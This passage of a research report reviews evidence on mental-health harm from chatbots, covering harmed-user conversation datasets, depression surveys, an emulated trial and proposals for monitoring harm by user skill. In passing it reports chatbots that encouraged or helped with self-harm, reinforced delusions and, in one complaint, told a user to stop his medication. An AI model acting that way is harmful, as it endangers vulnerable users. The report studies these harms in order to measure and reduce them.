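Even the largest collection of conversations from harmed users doesn't provide this. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, but only four of them gave any demographic information. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded conversations that were not in English or were hard for a computer to read. People who struggle with technology may also have found it harder to save and send their conversations.

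The messages are still evidence of how chatbots behave in a crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns conversations from 18 harmed users into a test and finds that current chatbots still encourage delusions in similar ways. Unlike SIM-VAIL, it uses real people's words, but those people's conversations had already gone wrong.

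### Surveys of depression and AI use

Surveys include people who have never seen a psychiatrist or complained about a chatbot. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 adults, 10.3% of whom said they used AI at least once a day. After adjustment for factors such as age, income and education, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it, so depression scores did not rise steadily with use.

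The link differed by age:

| Age | Difference in depression score linked to AI use | Daily users surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | No significant link | 214 |
| 25–44 | +1.22 | 1,159 |
| 45–64 | +1.38 | 624 |
| 65 and over | No significant link | 155 |

The paper's summary describes the link as strongest among younger users, but its results show the strongest link among people aged 45 to 64. The youngest and oldest groups contained few daily users, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link in those groups. Perlis and colleagues did find that the link varied with age when they tested for this, but they found no evidence that it varied with gender. They did not test whether it varied with education.

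Depression could lead to AI use as easily as the reverse. A depressed person may sleep badly, avoid friends and wait months for treatment, while a chatbot is available at any hour. The survey measured mood and AI use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. About 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the others. If depressed people were slightly more drawn to chatbots, this gap could appear without chatbots affecting anyone's mood.

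A survey of 952 people, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, has the same limitation. People who used AI several times a day reported more distress from psychosis-like experiences than less frequent users did (an average of 21.8 points versus 12.7).

Following people over time helps show whether AI use or depression came first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used earlier surveys to imitate a randomised trial, comparing changes in depression between people who used AI several times a week or more and others. Frequent users ended 0.18 points better on average, with a 95% interval from 0.94 better to 0.59 worse. This is evidence against a large average harm from frequent use, and it makes it more plausible that the link in the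 bigger survey arose because depression led people to use AI.

The follow-up provides much less evidence about whether a small group of users was harmed. A causal forest found no evidence that effects varied between users. But only 3,109 people, 16.3% of the original sample, answered the later survey, and someone having a psychotic episode is unlikely to respond.

What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between overall use and depression. Using AI to search for information was associated with slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and using it for companionship with slightly more. The survey also measured AI literacy, which shows that a large survey can include such a measure.

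### What monitoring would need

A monitoring system has to count both the chatbot users who come to harm and those who don't, and measure the skill of both groups. Only companies can count all their users, but they don't automatically know how skilled those users are. A company could invite a random sample of users to take a short test, such as the 12-question AICOS-S, and ask permission to link their scores to counts of worrying conversations.

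The company would need to test about 34,000 people in each group, in total less than 0.01% of 800 million users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a weekly rate of 0.14% among less skilled users and 0.07% among the rest. Many people would refuse the test, and those who agreed might be more skilled or more trusting than those who refused. The company could check for this by comparing the overall rate of worrying conversations among those who agreed with the rate among all users.

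Guessing users' skill from their writing would cost less than a voluntary test, but the company would mistake poor spelling for poor judgement and could use the guesses to find its most persuadable customers. Users who take the test at least know what the company has learned about them. To protect their privacy further, the company could publish only group totals and let independent researchers check the method.

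Even totals can identify people when they are small, so the Danish researchers could not publish exact numbers for kinds of harm that affected fewer than five patients. At a rate of 0.07%, a group needs more than 7,000 users before we would expect five cases. The groups would therefore have to be broad, such as people with low AI literacy, rather than narrow, such as people over 65 with low AI literacy and no experience of therapy.

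Even accurate rates for each group would not show what the chatbot caused. Less skilled users might have more crises for other reasons, such as poverty. If a company releases an update in stages, it can choose at random who gets it first, then compare the two versions among less skilled users to see which is safer for them. Comparing either version with no chatbot would require something like an encouragement trial.

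A monitoring system also needs a way for people to report harm that doesn't show up in a conversation. An October article in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that allegedly caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. Seven complaints are too few to estimate how common such harm is, especially since people may not know that the commission takes them.

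Public databases of AI incidents have a different weakness. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in one such database, treats the Danish study as a single incident, although it involved 38 patients. The entry also says that chatbot use directly led to harm, which the researchers said they had not established. A count of entries would therefore measure the number of reports rather than the number of people, and would omit the uncertainty in the original evidence.

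Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Clinicians could contribute too. The report on substance-induced psychosis suggests that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use, how often, why, and how this use affects their work and relationships. For research on user skill, clinicians could also ask whether patients check the chatbot's answers with anyone.

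People other than the user should be able to report harm. One complaint to the Federal Trade Commission came from a woman whose son had a breakdown after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication. The man who reads with difficulty might never fill in an online form, but his daughter could do it for him or describe the problem over the phone.

Having more than one channel also helps researchers estimate how many cases go unreported. Suppose clinics in a region report 40 cases, a public complaints line records 30, and six cases appear in both. The complaints line recorded six of the clinics' 40 cases, or 15%. If it recorded the same share of all cases, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200. Less skilled users may be likely to use neither channel, in which case the true number would be higher than 200.
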